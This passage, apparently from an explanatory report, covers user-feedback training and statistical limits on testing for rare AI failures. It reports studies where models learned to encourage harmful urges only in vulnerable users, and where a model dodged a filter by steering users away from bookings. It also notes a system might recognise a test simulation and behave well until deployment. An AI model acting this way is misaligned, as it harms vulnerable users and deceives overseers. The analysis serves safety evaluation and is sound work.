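Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. In the therapy setting, Williams, Carroll and colleagues then made only some users gameable and gave those users backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. When 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The model could also distinguish gameable users by other differences in their backgrounds, without an explicit statement that they were gullible.

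Adding ordinary safety examples did little to prevent this, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting it led the model to switch from lying about bookings to steering users away from making them, which was harder for the filter to detect.

The harmful models often scored about the same as the original model on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users were gameable, the scores did not differ. The added safety examples improved the scores but left the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting largely intact, so a developer relying on the benchmarks would have wrongly believed that the remedy had worked.

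The experiments show what this kind of training can do, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble and wrote the simulated users' instructions. They acknowledge that the feedback in the advice setting was unrealistic. They got similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but those are also far less capable than the models people use today.

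Real user ratings have since made the basic worry more plausible. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and outside researchers, looked for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million conversations. But in a separate collection of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. People who rate conversations may be unusual, and users may be especially grateful for help with the personal matters where these risks are concentrated. The ratings also cannot show that training on them made Claude worse, but they do show that such training would reward some of the conversations that carry these risks.

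### How an average hides the harm

Training on user feedback gives a model an incentive to target a minority of users when flattery wins more approval from them than honest replies do. In an invented example, 70% of all users approve of honest replies. Flattery irritates ordinary users, so only 60% of them approve of it, but 2% of users are gameable, and 95% of those approve.

| How the model behaves | Approval from ordinary users (98%) | Approval from gameable users (2%) | Overall approval |
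|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 70% | 70% | 70.0% |
| Flatters everyone | 60% | 95% | 60.7% |
| Flatters only gameable users | 70% | 95% | 70.5% |

A developer would quickly reject the model that flatters everyone. But the model that flatters only gameable users would beat the honest one in an A/B test large enough to detect a difference of half a percentage point. Other users would notice no change, and someone who read 100 random conversations would see about two with gameable users.

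The gain shrinks as the gameable group does, but it never becomes a loss, provided the model can tell the groups apart. It doesn't have to do this reliably. Flattering a gameable user raises approval by 25 points and flattering an ordinary one lowers it by 10, so flattery raises expected approval whenever the chance that a user is gameable exceeds 10/35, or about 29%. A model trained on these ratings could therefore raise its average approval even if most of the users it flatters are ordinary.

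### Measuring something better than approval

One remedy is to report results separately for different groups of users, but the results have to measure harm, as graders' judgements of the replies do. In the example, breaking down approval would make matters worse, because it would show an increase from 70% to 95% among the gameable users, as if the update had helped them most.

Breaking down approval by type of conversation can still show which conversations graders should check. Han and colleagues found that hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where an agreeable chatbot could plausibly do the most damage. A developer can also give a model two versions of the same query that differ only in signs of vulnerability and compare the replies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues used such pairs to show that their model responded differently to users who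 seemed vulnerable. This test works only if the tester thinks to vary the cue that the model responds to.

Another approach is to ask for ratings later, when users know how things turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a simulated version of this with a chatbot that advised customers in an online shop. Only the chatbot could see the products' features. Training it on ratings given straight after the conversation raised satisfaction but reduced the customers' real benefit, because the chatbot learned to claim that products met requirements they didn't meet. In the alternative, called hindsight simulation, another model simulated the purchase and its outcome before the customer gave a rating, so an exaggerated claim could no longer earn a good rating by raising the customer's hopes. Even an inaccurate simulator helps in this respect, as long as the chatbot's claims don't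 influence the simulated outcome.

Both kinds of chatbot were also tested on 200 people, who had to find products that met set requirements. Utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, with the full 1 for buying at the lowest price.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
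| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An evaluator with only the first row would have thought the two chatbots equally good.

This is strong evidence for the method when the outcome is quick and easy to check, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. But even in the shop, people who bought nothing learned nothing more before giving their second rating, so a chatbot that had wrongly talked them out of a good purchase would not have been penalized. The model in the booking experiment got past its filter in much the same way.

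Hindsight ratings are also least useful when users never realise that something went wrong. Sharma and colleagues found users who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". A later rating would reflect that regret. But most users who had adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement and acted on them still held those beliefs, so they would presumably have given Claude a thumbs-up in hindsight too.

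Developers could instead train on long-term outcomes, as OpenAI promised to do with user satisfaction. The easiest outcome to record is whether people keep using the product. Han and colleagues found that users who gave hearts to a larger share of messages on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. But people also return to a chatbot because they have become dependent on it, so developers can't use retention to tell good outcomes from bad ones. Health, debt or friendships would be better measures, but developers rarely have such data and users may not want them to. Developers would also struggle to work out which of several hundred replies contributed to an outcome a month later. Han and colleagues warn that even retention is much harder to predict from individual replies than hearts are.

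The most cautious option is to keep ratings out of training. Nie and colleagues went part of the way. They found that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common, and concluded that models of such reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward. They had also optimised their twelfth version too far. Their reward model for user traffic scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but people used the chatbots 2.9% less. Afterwards they aimed to keep that rate below 65%, and used predicted reactions only to help choose which replies to train on.

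That still lets ratings into the training data indirectly. Even if a developer removed them all, ratings would still shape the model as long as the developer released whichever candidate did best in an A/B test. Their influence would be much weaker, because each release is a choice among a few candidates, whereas training can draw on a million ratings. Paid annotators and the reward models trained on their choices have weaknesses too. In a test with artificial queries, Sharma and colleagues found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes gave a higher score to the reply that carried more risk of distorting the user's judgement.

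### Faults that users find first

Developers have good reason to consider user ratings because users notice things experts miss. Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share the priorities of a chatbot's users. A few hundred annotators also cannot represent the range of languages, jobs and habits among hundreds of millions of users.

Meta's chatbots, for example, often replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi. Nie and colleagues used failures from production traffic to correct this, and the failure rate on a set of difficult cases fell from 75% to 1.5%. Part of the cause was that their own reward model scored English replies to Hindi messages higher than Hindi replies, so checking the chatbot against that reward model would have hidden the fault.

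User feedback also helped to expose the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update, although the same kind of feedback had probably contributed to it. Feedback was among the signals that OpenAI monitored during the weekend after the release, when the company realised that its tests had missed the problem. In training, a thumbs-up automatically made similar replies more likely, whereas that weekend people at OpenAI read the signals and decided what they meant.

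This suggests that developers should treat ratings mainly as leads to investigate. Complaints are probably more useful than praise, because users also praise flattery and false reassurance, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users also dislike some correct replies. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes penalised the assistant for refusing requests it should refuse, and filtering the training data barely helped. Someone other than the user therefore has to check that the reply was at fault before the developer trains the model on the complaint.

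## What a clean test record shows about rare failures

Users can report only failures that have already happened. A developer worried about rare, very serious failures needs evidence before release, and that evidence is usually a test in which none occurred. A clean record puts an upper limit on how common such failures can be, but the limit is looser than it looks and depends on assumptions that often don't hold for a deployed AI system.

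### The zero-failure bound

Suppose every output has the same probability p of being a serious failure, regardless of how the other outputs turn out. The chance that n outputs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If the true rate of harmful outputs were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of tests of n outputs would find none. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper limit. After 10,000 clean outputs, the limit is 3 in 10,000, so a billion outputs could still include 300,000 harmful ones. To show that the rate is below one in a billion, a developer would need about three billion clean outputs.

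Running three billion tests is more practical for a language model than for an aircraft, because at a tenth of a cent per output they would cost $3 million. Checking the outputs is harder. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000 would raise 300,000 false alarms, and someone would have to dismiss every one before the developer could call the record clean. Graders also miss real failures. If a grader catches only half of them, a test of n outputs with no detected failures gives an upper limit of 6/n on the failure rate.

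One confirmed failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to 4.7/n. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warn in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that fixing a fault can introduce a new one, with no limit on how much worse the software could become. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the repaired program for a long time without trouble. Retraining a language model to fix a fault can change its answers to any query, so a strict evaluator would restart the count at zero rather than continue it.

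### Expected count and the chance of at least one failure

If a failure occurs once in a million outputs, a service that produces a million outputs should expect one failure. This is an average, and the chance of at least one failure is only 63%. There is a 37% chance of none, which the 26% chance of two or more balances out. The general formulas are

expected count = np

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

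| Outputs, at a failure rate of one in a million | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses the second formula to calculate how reliable flight software must be. The example program handles ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in a ten-hour flight. To keep the chance of any failure during the flight to one in a billion, the chance of failure on each input must be below about three in a thousand trillion.

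The expected number of failures is the better guide to total harm when each failure hurts one person, but the chance of at least one matters more when a single failure would be intolerable. When failures arrive together, the expected number can be high even if the chance of at least one is low. In April 2026, for example, the Chinese robotaxi service Apollo Go appeared to shut down suddenly, stranding cars across Wuhan, some of them on freeways. Several crashes seemed to result, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026).

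Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 breaks down on one day in 1,000. If the breakdowns are independent, there will be about one a day. If they all come from a shared fault, all 1,000 cars will break down on the same day and none on the other 999. Both cases average one breakdown a day, but a month's trial would reveal about 30 independent breakdowns and have a 97% chance of missing the shared fault. Copies of a language model resemble the cars with the shared fault, since they all have the same weights and therefore the same faults.

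### When outputs are not independent

The zero-failure bound treats every output as a fresh piece of evidence. Conversations with the same user are usually worth less than that, because they share the user's habits, wording and circumstances. If a test includes m conversations with each user, and ρ is the correlation between failures in any two of them, the equivalent number of independent conversations is roughly

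effective number = total number / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a developer collects 100,000 conversations, 100 from each of 1,000 users, and ρ is 0.1. The effective number of conversations is 100,000 / 10.9, or about 9,200. The upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3 in 100,000 to about 33 in 100,000.

If a few users are vulnerable, and the chatbot fails in a tenth of its conversations with them and never with anyone else, the correlation between conversations with the same user is about 0.1. A hundred conversations will almost certainly reveal whether a user is vulnerable, so a hundred more with the same person add almost no information. In effect, the developer has tested 1,000 users. Up to 3 in 1,000 people could still be vulnerable, which would mean failures in 3 of every 10,000 conversations. Doubling the number of conversations with each user would raise the effective number of independent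 conversations only to about 9,600, while doubling the number of users would raise it to about 18,300.

A developer with a clean record can't estimate ρ from that record, because it contains no failures to correlate. The developer has to use other data, such as milder failures that did occur.

Test designers create the same problem when they write many variations on a few tasks. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) analysed 949 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. The scenarios came from only 40 groups of user tasks. If an agent's success depended entirely on the group, a perfect record would give an upper limit of about 7% on its failure rate, not the 0.3% that 949 independent trials would give.

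### When use differs from the test

A clean record puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for queries drawn the same way as the test queries. If no query is more than c times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most c times the underlying rate for test queries, and the upper limit after n clean outputs becomes 3c/n. With c = 10, a clean test of 10,000 outputs gives a limit of 3 in 1,000.

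The limit gets much worse if the test leaves out some kinds of query completely. If these make up a share s of production traffic, the model might fail on every one of them, so the limit becomes

3c/n + s

When s is 1%, even a trillion clean outputs cannot bring the limit below 1%.

This is the worst case, and a model that handles familiar queries safely will usually handle similar new ones safely too. In Bhatti and Vaddina's analysis, a good record carried over fairly well to new requests of a familiar kind but poorly to new kinds. Using data from *HELM Safety*, they chose the least harmful of 44 models on some categories of request, then scored it on categories they had held back. It responded harmfully to 11% of the new requests on average, although for each held-back set, at least one model gave no harmful responses. When they split the requests at random, so that both sets contained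 the same categories, the chosen model was only 3 percentage points worse than the best one.

Models and their uses also change over time. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, accepts that it is normally wrong to assume an unchanging system, but still thinks the calculation is worth doing. If the evidence is too weak to support a claim even when nothing changes, it is certainly too weak to support that claim in the real world.

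### When one failure outweighs everything else

The bound limits how often failures occur but not how bad they are. Suppose one output in 100 contains a small error that costs 10 units, and one in a million causes a catastrophe that costs a billion. The expected loss per output is

0.01 × 10 + 0.000001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000.1 units

Nearly all of it comes from the catastrophe, which 99% of tests with 10,000 outputs will never include.

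| Catastrophes in the test | Share of tests | Average loss per output in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | about 0.1 |
| One | 1% | about 100,000 |

The sample average is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over a great many tests. But almost every test underestimates the loss by a factor of 10,000, and the rest overestimate it by a factor of 100.

Losses can cause the same trouble without a sharp division between small errors and catastrophes. A distribution of losses has a heavy tail if the chance of a loss greater than x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. A standard example is the power law

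P(loss > x) = x^(−α), for x of at least 1

If losses follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and tail exponent α, the average loss is α / (α − 1) when α is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. With α = 1.1, the average is 11. Losses above a size M contribute a share M^(1 − α) of the average. In a test of 10,000 outputs, there is a 37% chance that no loss exceeds 4,300, and losses above that size account for 43% of the true average. To reduce this missing share to 10%, a developer would typically need to test about 100 billion outputs. With an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, the missing share in a test of 10,000 outputs is about 0.1%.

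A sample average is misleading when much of the true average comes from a few losses larger than any the test is likely to contain. A single observation that makes up most of the total is a warning sign, but the average will look stable if the test missed all the large losses. Extreme-value methods try to extrapolate from the largest losses in a test to larger ones, but they need some losses to start from.

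A developer can also cap the loss. A record of 10,000 clean outputs puts no useful limit on the expected loss from an agent that might do unlimited damage. But if an agent's only danger is overspending, and the payment system blocks it from spending more than $100 at a time, the same record limits the expected loss to about three cents per output.

### What engineers concluded about aircraft software

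Aircraft engineers were arguing about what testing can show about rare failures long before chatbots existed. A commonly quoted requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight, though it officially excluded software faults. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that requirements like this had prompted their original paper. The requirement is less extreme than it sounds because, by the calculation they cite, a system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

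Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait for one failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing a single copy, they would wait 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, and one failure would still be too few for a good estimate.

They found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. A popular chatbot is in the opposite position, because its users can send more queries in a day than the developer sent in the whole test.

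Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem through Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives. For an observer who starts with no useful knowledge, they derived the chance that a program which has run for a time t₀ without failure will run for a further time t:

chance of no failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

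This probability is one half when t equals t₀, so an observer whose only evidence is 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds on another 1,000 hours without failure. The observer would need to see a billion such hours to justify even odds on a billion more.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem, because common faults show up early and each later fix removes a rarer one, so returns diminish. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. After 40 failures, the estimated average time to the next was 289 units of running time, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the estimate had risen to 1,054 units, but testing had taken 70 times that long. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error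 only once in every 5,000 years of running.

### What robotaxi mileage supports

Robotaxis now provide real data on a scale that once seemed out of reach. In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. At the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, the zero-failure bound requires 275 million miles without a death, at 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

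At the time, Google's fleet had driven itself about 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from 170 million in December 2025. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million in July.

However, Understanding AI reports that a motorcyclist died in September 2025 after running into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park. The motorcyclist was thrown into the path of another car. One death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million, whoever was at fault. Even if there were no others, a fleet as deadly as the national average would have had about a 20% chance of being involved in no more than one death over 271 million miles. Waymo acknowledges that it doesn't yet have enough mileage to compare fatal crashes statistically. It also advises against using national averages, because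 crash rates vary widely between places.

The mileage supports a much stronger conclusion about injuries. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had in the same areas, a difference of 55 crashes. That implies about three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. The 95% upper limit on Waymo's expected count is only about eight, so chance can't explain the difference.

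Waymo produced this comparison itself, but IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) supports its general direction. The institute, which American insurers fund, counted crashes serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

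The assumptions behind the bound still matter. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets, not freeways, and its cities get little snow. It also combines many versions of the software, because splitting the mileage by version would leave too little to assess each one. The combined mileage is good evidence about the service so far, but weaker evidence about the next version Waymo releases.

In the mailing-list discussion that Strigini joined, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly" because Kalra and Paddock had assumed only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a car is safe enough to allow on the roads in large numbers. Data from a large fleet become available only after somebody has already allowed it. This problem is more acute for chatbots.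 Releasing one to hundreds of millions of people generates enough trials to expose very rare failures within days, but the users bear the risk.

### Starting from a prior belief

Developers have some evidence about whether a car or a chatbot is safe before they test it, so an evaluator can reasonably count evidence beyond the test results. In a Bayesian analysis, this evidence determines the prior, the probabilities assigned before the test. But for very rare failures, the prior also determines most of the conclusion.

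Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure that a model never produces a certain catastrophic output, and knows how often the model would produce it otherwise. The model then produces 10,000 test outputs without a failure.

| Failure rate if the model has the fault | Chance of the fault before the test | Chance after the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.0005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 3.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 9.1% |
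| 1 in a million | 10% | 9.9% |

A clean test record practically rules out a common fault but provides almost no evidence about a rare one. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion for software that must run for a median of a million hours before failing. If engineers are prepared to test for only 1,000 hours, they essentially have to believe before testing that the software meets that requirement.

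A strong prior therefore needs strong evidence of its own, which could come from the developer's history. If each of n earlier products was safe, and the observer initially knew nothing about the developer's success rate, the chance that the next product is safe is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After five safe products this is 6/7, so there is a 14% chance that the next one is unsafe. Littlewood and Strigini think even this may be optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. For language models, that assumption is particularly doubtful when developers release a new model because it can do things its predecessors couldn't.

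### Structural arguments and safety cases

Engineers also argue from how a system works. They estimate the reliability of its parts and combine the estimates, or they prove that the design has some property. Such arguments can support far stronger claims than testing alone can, if their assumptions hold.

The most tempting assumption is that safeguards fail independently. Suppose a model produces a harmful reply to one query in 1,000, and an output classifier would fail to recognise a harmful reply to one query in 1,000. If the two are independent, harm gets through once in a million queries. But suppose all the failures occur on the hardest 1% of queries, where each safeguard fails 10% of the time. Each still fails on one query in 1,000 overall, but they fail together on

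0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = one query in 10,000

which is 100 times as often. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments with programs that separate teams wrote to do the same job. Running several versions together did improve reliability, but by much less than independence would imply. Some versions contained similar errors, and even unrelated versions tended to fail on the same difficult inputs.

Proofs have a different weakness, which is that the formal description of the system and its surroundings may be wrong. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. Open-ended conversation is very far from that kind of problem. The spending limit on an agent is much closer, because engineers can examine the payment system's code without understanding the model. Structural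 arguments are most convincing when they rely on a simple component like this one.

A safety case combines such arguments with test results in a documented explanation of why a system is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo uses one alongside its release process. Its other evidence includes a study in which its researchers reconstructed, in simulation, fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

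A clean record on tests based on human crashes is good evidence that the software avoids the errors that lead people to cause fatal crashes, but poor evidence about errors that people seldom make. For example, a study of human crashes would probably not have included what happened near San Francisco in October 2025. A routing mistake sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101, where it stopped in a traffic lane. A car swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two passengers complained of back pain.

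According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing of software, with the caveat that it is very hard to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction, which could set the alarm threshold for a guardrail such as ReGuard, avoids the need for a prior. It assumes only that past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. This already yields a striking result about clean tests. Suppose a grader gives each output a harm score, with no ties. If a developer tests n outputs and users then receive m more, the most harmful of them all is equally likely to be any one of the n + m. The chance that it reaches a user is therefore

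m / (n + m)

After a test of 10,000 outputs, there is a 99% chance that the next million will include something worse than anything in the test. If the test is followed by only as many outputs as it contained, the chance is one half, as in Littlewood and Strigini's formula.

With a threshold set from 99 unsafe situations, ReGuard would have at most a 5% chance of missing the next one. But this limit is an average in two senses, and either kind of averaging can hide a serious problem.

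The guaranteed miss rate is an average over all the sets of 99 situations that the engineers might have collected, but they have only one set, and it may be unlucky. If the scores vary continuously, about one set in 40 gives a threshold that misses more than 10% of unsafe situations. Engineers can reduce this risk by collecting more situations or choosing a more cautious threshold.

The 5% guarantee is also an average over situations. A guardrail could meet it while missing every danger to a particular 2% of users and 3% of dangers to everyone else. Engineers could set a separate threshold for that group, but they would first have to identify it and collect enough examples from it.

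The method also doesn't create information about rare events. To guarantee a miss rate of one in a million without blocking everything, engineers would need to calibrate the threshold on at least 999,999 unsafe situations, about as many as one would expect from the zero-failure bound.

Some statistical methods give a guarantee that holds for the particular data collected, not just on average over possible data sets. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, by the assurance company DNV, describes one for robots and vehicles. It uses importance sampling, which tests risky conditions more often and then corrects for the extra testing. The method gives an upper limit on the true probability of failure at a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9%. DNV stresses that the limit depends on the simulator being realistic and on the testers knowing which conditions the system will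 normally meet.

### Learning from simulated catastrophes

The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a formal setting in which a learner can study catastrophes before any real ones occur. It is a version of the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among K options, called arms, to find out which gives the highest reward. In Taylor's version, each arm is a possible way for an AI system to behave. During an exploration phase, the learner may choose catastrophic arms, because the consequences are simulated or human overseers merely evaluate them. It must then pick one arm for deployment.

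The payoff of arm i on input x is

M(x, i) = R(x, i) − C(x, i) / τ

where R is the ordinary reward, C measures whether a catastrophe occurs, and τ is the risk tolerance. If τ is one in a million, one catastrophe cancels out a million units of reward.

A standard bandit algorithm draws inputs from the deployment distribution p, and most of them reveal nothing about catastrophes. To find an arm whose average payoff is within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs a number of steps proportional to

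K (b + 1/τ)² ln(1/δ) / ε²

where b is the largest possible reward. With a tolerance of one in a million, the middle factor is about a trillion. Part of this comes from the choice of algorithm. By the zero-failure bound, a learner could check that one arm's catastrophe rate was below τ with about 3/τ clean trials, or three million.

Taylor's method gives the learner a guess about where each arm's catastrophes would occur. Let qᵢ(x) be the true distribution of inputs on which arm i causes catastrophes, and q̂ᵢ(x) the guess. The guess may be poor, but it must give every catastrophic input at least 1/a of its true share:

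q̂ᵢ(x) ≥ qᵢ(x) / a

The learner draws ordinary inputs from p to measure reward and suspicious inputs from q̂ᵢ to look for catastrophes. It multiplies each catastrophe it finds by p(x) / q̂ᵢ(x), to correct for having looked in a dangerous place. It also caps the penalty at a(b + ε), which is large enough to rule out a bad arm but prevents one observation from swamping all the others. The number of steps is now proportional to

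K (b + a(b + ε))² ln(1/δ) / ε²

The risk tolerance τ has disappeared from the formula, so avoiding one-in-a-billion catastrophes takes no more steps than avoiding one-in-a-thousand catastrophes.

The zero-failure bound helps explain why. Suppose a is 100. If an arm has any catastrophic inputs, each draw from the guess has at least a 1% chance of hitting one, so about 300 clean draws are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the arm has none. If the learner drew from p instead, it would need three billion clean trials to show that the rate was below one in a billion.

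The saving comes entirely from the guess, which has to be adequate for every arm and every catastrophic input, including failures that nobody has imagined. If the guess gives no weight to the inputs on which an arm is catastrophic, the learner can finish exploring with a clean record and choose that arm. The learner must also know the deployment distribution, and at least one arm must be free of catastrophes. The simulation has to be safe, because a system that could escape from it might cause a real catastrophe during exploration. It also has to be convincing, because a system that could recognise it might behave well until deployment.

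## Forecasting rare harmful outputs from small tests

A test with no harmful outputs can hide large differences in how likely each query was to produce one. Suppose two queries each got a refusal. If a developer sampled 10,000 more outputs for each, one query might get only refusals while the other got 50 sets of dangerous instructions. Such differences among tested queries help predict how risky the worst untested queries will be.

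### Elicitation probability

The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that a single sampled response to it shows a given behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used it in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast what a model would do in a large deployment from a much smaller test. If the behaviour is one exact output, a developer can calculate this chance without sampling, because a single run of the model gives the probability of every token in that output. For a broader behaviour, such as giving usable instructions in any wording, the developer has to sample many outputs and count how many show it.

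If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

worst-query risk = the largest pᵢ

behaviour frequency = the share of queries with pᵢ above a threshold τ

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers every query in a set once. It can be high even if no single query is likely to produce one. With 100,000 queries that each have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, the worst-query risk is only 0.01%, but the aggregate risk is 99.995%.

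### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A test of 1,000 queries shows roughly how bad the worst query in 100 or in 1,000 is. To estimate the worst in 100,000, Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score is about −2.6 when p is one in a million, −1.5 when p is 1% and 0.4 when p is 50%. It has no upper or lower limit, so any forecast of the score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

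They then rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the Gumbel family, and that the share S of queries scoring above ψ therefore follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale when ψ is high:

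ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. If ψ(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, then S is 1/n at that point, and

−ln n = aψ(n) + b

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

The paper prints the last line with ln n − b, which does not follow from the line before and must be a misprint. To find a and b, Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. Converting the result back to a probability gives

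−ln p(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

so −ln p shrinks by the same factor every time the number of queries grows tenfold.

In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability, p, of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one of one in 10,000. As the number of queries grows tenfold, −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. The forecast assumes that it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase.

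| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1 million | 2.7 | 6.5% (forecast) |

These figures correspond to a = −5.7 and b = −19.5. With the misprinted sign, the formula would give the worst query in 100 a probability of about 99%, whereas the test measured one in a million.

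A developer who sampled one output for each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no failures. But a set of 100,000 queries is forecast to include one that produces the harmful output about once in 60 attempts.

The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the test. If the elicitation probability of the worst query in 1,000 were about a third as high, the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop from 1.7% to 0.3%. If it were three times as high, the forecast would rise to about 6%. A new random sample of queries could easily change the highest probability by that much, which is one reason to fit the line to ten scores instead of two.

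### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues mainly tested the method on 19 pieces of dangerous chemical or biological information. For each one, a language model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw it out of two Claude models from 2024 and their two base models. The researchers calculated the probability that each query would produce one particular sentence containing the information. They then used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 others.

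The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give a developer false confidence. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, underestimated the true value 72% of the time.

The forecasts were still wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders on average, a factor of about 3,000. But most of these errors concerned very small probabilities, so the average absolute error was under two percentage points.

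The straight line gave better forecasts than the normal distribution for the other measures too:

| What the forecast concerned | Average error with the straight line | Average error with the normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | factor of 50 | factor of 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk | factor of 20 | factor of 330 |

The straight line's tendency to overestimate may arise because the Gumbel result also covers distributions whose tails curve gently downwards on a logarithmic scale, including the normal distribution. A straight line fitted to part of such a curve runs above it beyond that part, so it predicts too many very risky queries, and the error grows with distance. In a later experiment, Jones and colleagues did find that overestimates grew with the length of the forecast.

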